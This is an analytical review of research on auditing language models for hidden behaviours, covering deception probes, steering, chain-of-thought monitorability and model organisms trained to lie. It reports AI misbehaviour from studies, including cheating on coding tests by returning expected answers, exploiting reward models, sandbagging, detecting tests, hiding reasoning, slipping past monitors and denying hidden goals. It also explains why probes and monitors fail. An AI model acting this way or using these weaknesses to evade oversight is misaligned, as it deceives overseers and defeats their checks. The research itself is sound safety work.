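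An investigator can have relevant evidence and still not reach the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the right subject. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating, which would have been easy to confirm if the investigator had thought of it.

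Low success with an internal tool is therefore weak evidence that the information wasn't in the activations, because a better investigator might have used the same output well. But a tool that confuses its user is still a poor one for an audit that has to take place now.

### Bad features or bad tools

Honesty steering is the best test of whether AuditBench's results are evidence against local features or only against the tools that used them, because Herbster and colleagues repeated that part of the experiment with a better tool. AuditBench computed its honesty direction from a single pair of conversations that differed only in the final reply. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios in which Llama had failed in some way, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. They collected an honest and a dishonest reply to each, averaged the activations over each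 reply, and fitted a direction that separated the honest replies from the dishonest ones.

They also steered more selectively. The original tool added the same list of numbers at every token. The new one first takes the reading ρ of the activation h along the honesty direction v, which has length 1. If ρ is below a threshold m, it moves the activation to a target reading s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

If ρ is at or above m, the method leaves the activation unchanged. With m = 0 and s = 3, for example, it moves a token with ρ = −1 to ρ = 3 and leaves a token with ρ = 2 as it is. A second version reflects the activation across the threshold instead.

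With these tools, the investigator found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in models that had learned from documents. On the same models, an investigator found 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering, so the tool caused most of the original failure. Sheshadri and colleagues reported similar results for text completion with a helper, 86.6% and 82.6% on models of these types. Herbster and colleagues did not test the models that had learned from conversations, which are harder to audit.

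This supports using local features in audits, but it isn't evidence that an auditor can detect deception by reading one. The investigator still learned about the hidden behaviour from what the steered model wrote. Steering with the direction made the model's behaviour more revealing, much as subtracting the direction for test awareness did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The same direction might work badly as a detector. Herbster and colleagues found that activations on neutral text, such as exam questions, often fell near or below the threshold that separated honest from dishonest replies, so a detector with that threshold would have flagged ordinary exam answers as dishonest. For the same reason, the first version of their tool altered activations that needed no correction, and Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge dropped from 82.2% to 65.8%.

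Other evidence suggests that implanted behaviours leave a compact trace inside a model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and finds that the changes in behaviour are concentrated in the dominant direction of the difference. AuditBench's internal tools didn't make that comparison. Its sparse autoencoder and activation oracles read activations on 50 general questions, where a behaviour that appears only with certain users might leave little trace, so these tools also depend on the choice of prompts.

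Not every model is likely to contain such a compact trace. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely in training. If so, AuditBench was a favourable test for internal tools, yet all of them did worse than the three behavioural tools that had a helper model.

### From behaviours to a goal

An auditor who has found many odd behaviours may still not know what connects them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They gave hundreds of models known behaviours, then trained one set of weight adjustments that led all of these models to report their own. An investigator with the add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next-best tool. These figures seem to come from an earlier version of the benchmark,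 so they aren't directly comparable with the 58.0% for text completion.

Shenoy and colleagues then applied the add-on to a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game. The model's answers to 100 questions acknowledged 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the add-on. None of the answers acknowledged the goal behind all 52, which was to get high scores from reward models.

A behavioural auditor can reply that the goal is still visible in behaviour, because it leads to behaviour that a list of habits wouldn't predict. One of the 16 behaviours was a bias the model had never practised in training. The model had apparently extended its habit of exploiting reward models to a new case, as one would expect if it had the general goal. An auditor who suspected this could invent another bias, tell the model about it, and see whether the model started to exploit it too. But the auditor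 has to suspect the goal before designing this test, and AuditBench's investigator often failed at that step.

### What a behavioural audit can miss

Any behavioural audit covers only a sample of what a model might do. If a share f of conversations would trigger a hidden behaviour, and an auditor draws n conversations at random, the chance of never seeing the behaviour is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The human auditor who identified Anthropic's saboteurs had about 2,100 transcripts. If a behaviour occurred in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of that size would have about an 81% chance of missing it completely. The auditor would need roughly 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some people who test models before release told Axios that they now get far less time to do it (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

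Good auditors can do much better than random sampling because they choose which conversations to test. User sampling, in which the model writes as a user, found the bias towards Anthropic's researchers because the model's training led it to write questions about them. But a model might have a trigger that it doesn't reveal when writing as a user, and then the auditor would have to guess it.

More tests don't help much if the model recognises all of them as tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often do this. A model that recognises a test may give the answers evaluators seem to expect. Tools that examine a model's internals have an advantage here, since natural language autoencoders have revealed signs that a model suspected it was being tested, even when it never said so.

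A single answer can also be uninformative in principle. An unmodified Llama and an AuditBench model can write the same denial of having a secret agenda, though only the Llama's is true. A behavioural auditor has to find some other situation in which the two models act differently, whereas defenders of local detectors hope that the models' activations differ during the denial. If two models would act alike in every possible situation, Dennett's approach gives no reason to call only one of them deceptive, but auditors only ever know that two models have acted alike so far.

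### Outputs and reasoning that reveal less

Auditors and monitors rely on models' actions and on the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Bengio, Bloom and colleagues (2025) argued that this reasoning gives people a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, though they acknowledged that some misbehaviour would get through. The UK AI Security Institute warned in May 2026 that this reasoning could become less useful as evidence as models improved, and has since tracked the problem in its pre-release tests.

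The institute published its results on December 2, 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A news report in Chinese, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes.

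A model that can do this much without writing anything down could perhaps plan a deception the same way. An auditor would still see what the model did but would have less evidence of why, and the reasons often distinguish a deception from a mistake.

The institute also instructed models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. This shows what models can do when told to, but the institute gives no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

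Another test used a monitor that was given a model's actions but not its reasoning. In simulations, recent models got past their restrictions without raising an alarm more often than earlier models did, but the monitor caught nearly all of the attempts that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it has seen no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

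## Does a deception signal keep its meaning across contexts?

If models write down less of their reasoning, auditors have more reason to look for a signal inside the network. But the signal has to mean the same thing from one conversation to the next, and it may not, even when the weights stay fixed. Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, gave an early reason to doubt it. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. This leaves features such as "hot liquid" and "burnt odour", but also "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Starting with a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave different features. Smolensky concluded that a network has no single pattern for coffee, only a family of similar patterns that vary with context.

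Researchers still find directions by subtraction, as Goodfire did for reward hacking, so they face the same problem. Suppose an activation has three numbers, which represent brown liquid, liquid touching porcelain and liquid touching tin. Subtracting the activation for the empty container leaves (1, 1, 0) for coffee in a cup and (1, 0, 1) for coffee in a can. A detector built from cups takes the dot product with (1, 1, 0), which gives 2 for coffee in a cup but only 1 for coffee in a can, so a threshold of 1.5 would miss the can. The direction (1, 0, 0) would work for both with a lower threshold, but a researcher who had only studied cups would have no reason to prefer it.

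Smolensky thought the patterns were still useful because they are similar enough across contexts to function almost like a symbol that is identical every time. The example therefore supports defenders of approximate locality about as much as their critics.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued that patterns like these can't explain why thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary (Lormand 1991, *Connectionist Languages of Thought*). Fodor and McLaughlin argued that networks are an inadequate basis for a theory of cognition if they can't explain this, and at best a way of implementing the symbolic theories they were meant to replace if they explain it through processes that respond to the parts of a thought. Hadley describes the argument as resting on nomological necessity,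 which roughly means that a theory must make systematic thought a matter of law, not merely show that it is possible. Lormand thinks Smolensky's coffee patterns do contain real, recurring parts.

These philosophers were discussing human thought, but their dispute gives auditors some hope. A model that can lie about cities, chemistry and its own plans presumably reuses something from one lie to the next. However, it might reuse a process spread over many layers, which a detector at one layer could miss.

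### Why a detector can fail in a new context

A detector may work in one context and fail in another because its direction is still active but the rest of the network uses it differently, as toy network C does with s during a play. Alternatively, the detector may always have tracked something that accompanied deception in its training examples, such as a villainous character. Or deception may be several different things, and the signal that a good bluffing detector picks up may be absent when a model conceals an ability.

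Only a change in a direction's role is evidence that a feature's meaning depends on the rest of the network. If a detector tracks a correlate of deception, better training examples can correct it. If there are several kinds of deception, a set of detectors can cover them. If a direction changes roles, the auditor also has to read whatever in the context causes the change.

### Lying on instruction

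In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simple change of context, an instruction to lie. They asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to label factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One told the model to be honest, one told it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, and a neutral one did neither. Most of the statements were simple sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, or negated and combined versions of them, and two further collections had more varied claims. On the simple sentences, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma's from 98% to 16%.

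The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to compare the models' average features under each prompt. The honest and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features at every layer. The deceptive prompt produced quite different ones, with the sharpest change in Llama between layers 10 and 16 and the largest difference in Gemma at layer 21. In Llama, one feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 was strongly active only under the deceptive prompt.

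Long and colleagues describe these features as flipping, but this isn't evidence that any feature changed roles. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the features at layers 16 and 32 are different features. A feature that is active under one prompt and inactive under another may also mean the same thing under both. The deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and a feature that responded only to those words would produce the same result. Such a feature wouldn't help catch a model that lies without being told to.

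Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict which answer the model was about to give. The probes worked well under all three prompts and were most accurate near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the deceptive prompt leaves the model's factual knowledge intact and that later layers turn it into the opposite answer. This is plausible because a model that reliably picks the wrong answer must have information about the right one.

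But the researchers trained a separate probe for each prompt, and the probes predicted the model's answer rather than the truth. When a model lies, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so someone who knows it is lying can recover the truth by reversing the probe's output. An auditor doesn't know whether the model is lying, and so can't tell whether to reverse the output. A better test would be to train a probe for truth under the honest prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one.

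### A conversation that reverses the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did apply one direction unchanged in different contexts. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model, yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and recorded the activation at the answer. Using questions about basic facts, they fitted a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarised how well it worked with a margin:

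margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the reading along the direction, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If the reading is 2 for the factual answer and −1 for the other, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two readings are swapped, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means the detector is systematically wrong, which is worse than being noisy.

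The margin became negative after just three exchanges in which a user declared "opposite day" and the model gave reversed answers. The direction might therefore have tracked something correlated with truth, such as "the answer I am supposed to give". To rule this out, the researchers fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to separate factual from non-factual answers in both.

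They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new direction still worked on general questions after both conversations, but its margin became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. The result was similar when Gemma took part in a consciousness conversation itself. Gemma's accuracy when answering the questions changed in much the same way:

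| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

An auditor who suspected a problem halfway through the chakras conversation and tested the detector with a few science questions would have found it working well.

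It is less clear that the direction's meaning changed. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched with the speaker. The readings changed much less after a science-fiction story that the model had presented as fiction. In the chakras conversation, the margin partly recovered when they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The researchers think the model was playing a role, not changing its beliefs. If so, the direction may have represented "true according to the character I am playing" all along, a correlate of truth that the opposite-day examples failed to remove.

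Under either explanation, the detector would mislead someone relying on it, because a false claim about chakras would look factual. But the experiment doesn't show that the detector missed a knowing falsehood. For that, Gemma must still have believed the claim was false, and the researchers didn't search the rest of its activations for such a belief. The consciousness questions are also debatable, since they count a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer. The chakras questions are less ambiguous, which is partly why the researchers included them.

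Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. In smaller versions of Gemma 3, the reversal was somewhat weaker at 12 billion parameters and mostly absent at 4 billion. The problem may therefore grow as models get better at adapting to context, though three sizes of one model are weak evidence.

### One probe or several

A deception detector also has to work on different kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether a single probe can do this. They started with a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025. The model processes each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. A probe is trained to identify which instruction the model was given. The method excludes the last five tokens of the statement so that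 the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens the probe read. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random deceptive reply above a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the statements 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

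The researchers interpret this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the subject of the statement. But these percentages depend partly on how much they varied each factor. Different instructions can also introduce different correlates, which would affect the AUC just as different intentions would.

The researchers then compared probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The default probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative, which they chose using a small separate sample, reached 0.721. When they instead chose the best probe for each set from those based on particular types of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, the average was 0.797.

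The larger gain is partly luck, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it scored on the same data. To check how much was luck, they split each set in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of 16 types of deception. For 8 of the 16 types, the probe designed for that type was among the best three, compared with about 3 types by chance. So the probes do seem somewhat specialised. But many gave similar scores to the same replies. For example, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks and white lies formed one closely related group, so there may be far fewer distinct signals than named types of deception.

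Variety doesn't easily explain the default probe's worst result, an AUC of 0.374 on the part of the MASK benchmark about facts the model knows. A probe that detected no relevant signal should score close to 0.5, so a score this low means the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model had to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, but it answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The default probe flagged this answer as deceptive, whereas a probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may react when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. In that case, it would be detecting a correlate of deception, such as departing from a role. The result would also fit a change in what the direction itself does in the network.

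The activations do contain enough information to separate the replies. For nine of the ten sets, probes trained on part of the set reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on the rest. These probes could have used quirks of each set, so their scores are an upper bound rather than a realistic estimate.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, which is that probes tend to pick the wrong part of a signal that does carry over. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports in which the model could conceal insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the role-playing activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and searched for the components that worked best on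 each new task. The probe's weights still came only from role-playing, but its AUC rose to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports, with an average of 15 components, and to 0.832 on sandbagging, with an average of 14.

The search could succeed even if the different deceptions had no signal in common, so its success doesn't show that they share one. On both the role-playing data and the new task, each of the 100 components separates lies from honest replies in one of two directions. If the tasks were unrelated, the directions would still match for about half of the components by chance, and a search that used labelled examples from the new task could select those.

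A second method avoids this weakness because it uses no data from the new tasks. A language model read examples of what each component responded to and rated how likely the component was to apply beyond role-playing. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUC on the insider-trading reports to 0.881, achieving 78% of the search's improvement. On sandbagging, the AUC reached only 0.662, achieving 25% of the improvement. The original probe had relied heavily on components that didn't transfer to the new tasks.

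Much of the failure on insider trading is therefore explained by reading a correlate of deception, since choosing more general components fixed most of the failure without new examples. Sandbagging may be a different kind of deception, or the language model may have been poor at recognising the relevant components. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the components, and they used one model and one source of training examples.

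### False statements that deceive nobody

One way to find a correlate is to keep it and take away the deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. One had learned from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and the other from role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues gave the model harmless tasks that resembled deception, and counted how often each probe raised a false alarm:

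| Task | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactual statements, reciting an actor's line | 87–100% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing or translating a lie | Below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% for the instruction probe, 96% for the role-playing probe |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to things such as role-playing, false statements or the topic of deception, and not to an intention to deceive. They are clearly right about intention, since a sarcastic remark about the Mona Lisa being unknown isn't meant to fool anyone. But the low rates suggest that the topic of deception isn't enough to set off the probes. The recital, paraphrasing and translation tasks all used lies from the same role-playing scenarios, so if the topic were enough, the probes should have raised alarms about as often on translations as on recitals.

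The results for the instruction probe suggest that it may track statements the speaker knows are false, whether or not anyone is deceived. The speaker knows this in sarcasm and the game, but a medieval peasant who says that people can see evil spirits believes it, and a translator isn't asserting anything. The alien would also fit if its answers were often true, as in the published example, where it correctly names Russia as the largest country. This is only a guess from a handful of tasks, and it can't also hold for the role-playing probe, given that probe's 96% rate on the peasant.

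If the guess is right, the instruction probe's direction kept its meaning across all these tasks, but "deception probe" was the wrong name for it. A detector for knowingly false statements would still be useful where sarcasm is rare, as in a coding assistant, though it would miss deception that uses only true statements.

### Removing the signal

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters, by deleting features. This should work if deception depends on only a few of them. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, deleted up to 50 of the features most active on the false ones, and then trained the model on false statements again. Each deletion sharply reduced the model's deception score, but the score recovered within a few rounds of training and showed no lasting decline after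 ten cycles. Over the same cycles, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

Kapelko takes this as evidence that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its other abilities, but the experiment only weakly supports this. Training a model on false statements teaches it to produce them, so the recovery may be new learning rather than an existing backup. The perplexity rose mostly during this training, which could have damaged the model's general language ability even if the deleted features were unrelated to that ability. Kapelko acknowledges that a comparison with deleting random features would have strengthened the evidence.

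DistilGPT-2's small size also seriously limits the study. The study defines deception as answering falsely when a prompt asks for a false statement, and nothing suggests that the model can track what a reader believes. The results could come from a network with many separate signals for falsehood, a feature score that picked out features that merely correlate with falsehood, or a network that learned the task anew. They provide little evidence about whether one direction changes its meaning while the weights stay fixed.

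### Steering the same direction in two contexts

Gupta and colleagues argue that claims about what causes a behaviour require interventions. To find out why a detector failed, an auditor could steer its direction by the same amount in the context where it worked and the one where it failed, then see whether the model lies more or less. The likely results are:

| Why the detector failed | Effect where it worked | Effect where it failed |
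|---|---|---|
| The direction changed roles | Changes how often the model lies | Has a different effect, perhaps the opposite |
| The detector read a correlate | Little or no effect on lying | Little or no effect on lying |
| The contexts involve different kinds of deception | Changes how often the model lies | Little effect, but another direction controls lying there |

In a similar experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations, just before its answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". Steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer no after the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

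This is the best evidence in these studies that a direction sometimes changes roles within a fixed network and sometimes doesn't. But it concerns yes-or-no answers, not lying. The researchers also steered at a different point in the text from where they took the factuality readings, so the result doesn't explain why those readings reversed.

A direct test would need a model that can be shown to know a fact and lie about it in two settings, such as a role-playing scenario and a MASK test. Researchers could copy the reading along one direction from an honest reply into a lying one, rather than adding an arbitrary amount, to keep the reading within its normal range. If this made the model more honest in both settings, the direction would have the same role in each. If the model became more honest in one setting but less honest in the other, the direction would behave like s in network C.

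A failed intervention would be harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues cite Wattenberg and Viégas's finding that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for controlling it. A detector might therefore identify lies accurately in both settings even if steering along its direction had no effect.

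## Does a deception signal keep its meaning when the network is retrained?

Developers often retrain their models, so a probe that works in every context today may fail after the next round of training. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview. An auditor needs to know whether a probe fitted to an earlier version of a model still detects lies in the current one and, if it doesn't, whether a new probe would.

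If a feature's identity depends on its relations to the rest of the network, there is a simple argument that no probe can detect the same feature after retraining. Retraining changes almost all of those relations at once, so the retrained network would have none of the old features.

### If every relation counts

Philosophers have met a similar argument in the debate over holism about word meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore thought holism had absurd consequences. Suppose Fred comes to believe that brown cows are dangerous. He now infers "dangerous" from "brown cow", so if every inference counts towards meaning, "brown cow" no longer means what it meant to him last week. Anyone who disagrees with Fred about cows would then have a different concept from his. Fred couldn't really change his mind either, because the sentence he later rejected would mean something different from the one he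 had accepted.

A single training step typically changes most of a network's weights by a tiny amount. The model then behaves almost exactly as it did before, and a probe's readings hardly change. Strict holism implies that the model loses all its features at every such step, so it is a poor guide to whether a probe will keep working.

The obvious fix is to let only some relations determine meaning, but Fodor and Lepore replied that nobody had a principled way to choose them. An auditor has an easier task than a philosopher, because the auditor only has to find out by experiment which changes to the network stop the signal from predicting lies.

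Paul Churchland made a different reply, which was that people can understand each other if their concepts are similar, without being identical. He pictured a network's possible activations as a space in which each concept has a position, and compared concepts by their positions. Fodor and Lepore objected that positions are comparable only if the two spaces have the same dimensions, which brings back the demand for identity. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered them with a measure that doesn't need shared dimensions. For every pair of inputs i and j, it takes the distance between their activations in one network,

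d_ij = ‖h(x_i) − h(x_j)‖

then does the same in the other network and correlates the two lists of distances. They trained small networks to classify colours and found strong correlations between networks that received the colours in different formats or had different numbers of hidden units.

This answers the quick argument well, because it lets a feature survive retraining to a degree. It is less helpful to someone who wants to keep using an old probe. Suppose three statements have the activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) before retraining, and (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 3) afterwards. The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5 in both cases, so by Laakso and Cottrell's measure nothing has changed. But a probe that reads the first number gives 0, 3 and 3 before retraining and 0, 0 and −4 afterwards, so it is no longer useful.

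### Recognising a feature by its neighbours

If retraining changes the directions of features but preserves the relations between them, an auditor might be able to find a feature in a new network by its relations to the other features. Lässig (2025) tried this in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A theory of consciousness motivated the work, but the method is also relevant to auditing.

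Each network had ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled them and tried to work out which neuron stood for which digit, using only how similar the neurons' incoming weights were to one another. The similarities form a ten-by-ten table, G. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose labels were known, then searched all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's neurons for the one that brought its table closest to the average:

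best ordering = the σ that minimises ‖G_reference − G_σ‖

Here G_σ is the new network's table with its rows and columns in the order σ.

This method identified every neuron correctly in all ten test networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. In networks trained in the standard way, it identified 38% of neurons correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so an auditor who looked only at their performance couldn't have predicted which would be readable.

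The method worked better when it used many relations between neurons rather than a few. With only two neurons it did no better than guessing, because their similarity is the same in both directions and can't be used to tell them apart. Accuracy relative to chance rose with each neuron added. In a related test, a trained decoder became much less accurate when it was given only the target neuron's similarities to the other nine, without the similarities among those nine. The method also worked well between networks with different hidden layers.

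So a part's relations to the rest of the network can be enough to identify what it represents, at least when every network has learned the same ten categories. Deception is harder to identify this way because the auditor would need to know how lying relates to a model's other concepts, and those relations may have changed in a model that has learned to hide something.

The tools used to find features can also be unstable. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one large dictionary for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the entries had a counterpart in another run. These differences came entirely from the tool. So if an auditor trains a new dictionary after an update and the old "deception" entry is missing, the model may still represent deception as it did before.

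### Stable signals and recoverable ones

A signal is stable if a probe fitted before retraining still works afterwards without adjustment. It is recoverable if the auditor can find it again by fitting a new probe to the retrained model. Toy network B's signal was recoverable, because refitting network A's probe to network B would have corrected the probe.

Refitting the probe requires labelled examples, and an auditor looking for a hidden goal has no examples of the model lying about that goal. The best the auditor can do is fit the probe on ordinary lies, such as false answers to trivia questions, and hope that it also responds to lies about the goal. Two studies from 2026 got very different results on whether it does.

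### Lies that came from training

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares lies that a prompt asks for with lies that a model has learned through training. The comparison required model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. But a model trained to repeat a falsehood may believe it or produce it by reflex, and neither is lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms, including AuditBench's, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some detectors may therefore have failed on these models because the models weren't lying.

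They therefore trained 13 organisms of their own. They gave seven hidden behaviours to two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, and left out one combination that didn't lie consistently. One organism assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another gets maths questions wrong in English but denies underperforming. All 13 mention the secret in their written reasoning before they deny it.

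The researchers checked that the beliefs were more than a memorised script by trying tasks unlike those in training. One task asked the gender organisms to translate sentences into French, where "I was very pleased" takes a different form for a man and a woman. The organisms used the gender they had learned in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the unfamiliar maths questions. Scores may have fallen short of 100% because a model could often give an acceptable answer without using its belief.

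The researchers then compared four detectors. The first was a language model that read the organism's written reasoning and judged whether it had lied. The second was the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on honest and deceptive instructions. The third, the researchers' own, read the organism's activation at its yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The fourth used no activations and instead checked the probabilities of the organism's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions for patterns that indicate lying.

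All four did better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie. That result covers 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. On the organisms, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning did much worse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
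|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These are medians. The judge of written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which is what the judge looks for.

The table suggests that some of the signal survives retraining. The instruction probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to guessing, but its AUC of 0.75 means that it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. A detector that catches only 5% of lies but clears 99% of honest answers also has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so much of the damage was probably to the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies.

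The organisms also lie about different things from the prompted models, which mostly lied about trivia. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the subject, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen models to keep the gender secret. The instruction probe and the unrelated questions had a balanced accuracy near chance on these prompted versions too, so their failure may be unrelated to retraining. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted versions, so only its drop suggests that retraining was the cause.

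### Many more examples of lying

A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same organisms in *Telling FIBS* (2026). FIBS is a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. Almost all of these falsehoods can be recognized from the transcript alone. Many of the transcripts consist of an existing conversation, in which the model answered honestly or dishonestly, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". Each reply is sometimes true and sometimes false, so a probe can't succeed by associating one of the words with lying.

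This design makes refitting easy because the labels depend on the text and not on which model wrote it. A researcher can run the same transcripts through any model, record the activations and train a new probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for nine models from three families. They tested the probes as monitors in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to do something harmful alongside its assigned work. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probes were far less accurate on the smallest model of each family, and they were still improving with more training data when all of it had been used.

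The probes also use activations from more of the network than most probes do. Even the simplest kind fits a direction at each of six layers and averages the six results. The axial probe, which makes the fewest assumptions about how a model represents lying, is a small neural network that combines activations from those six layers and from every token of the last exchange. For the organisms' base model, it has about 7.6 million parameters, while the six directions together have about 31,000.

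To test a denial, the researchers ask the organism whether it responded truthfully and supply each possible answer in turn. The score is

contrast = f("Yes") − f("No")

where f is the probe's estimate that the latest answer is false. If the organism has just lied, "Yes" is another falsehood and "No" is a confession, so the contrast should be high. If it was honest, the contrast should be low. Subtracting one from the other cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

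The organisms had to answer questions about a hidden goal they had and about goals they lacked. The researchers removed the written reasoning before the probe read the denial. They also recorded the model's own answer probabilities, meaning how strongly it leaned towards "No" when asked whether it had been truthful:

| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUC | Model's own answer probabilities, AUC | Lies the probe caught with at most 2% false alarms |
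|---|---|---|---|
| Steers some customers to Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Promotes animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Overpraises Anthropic's researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

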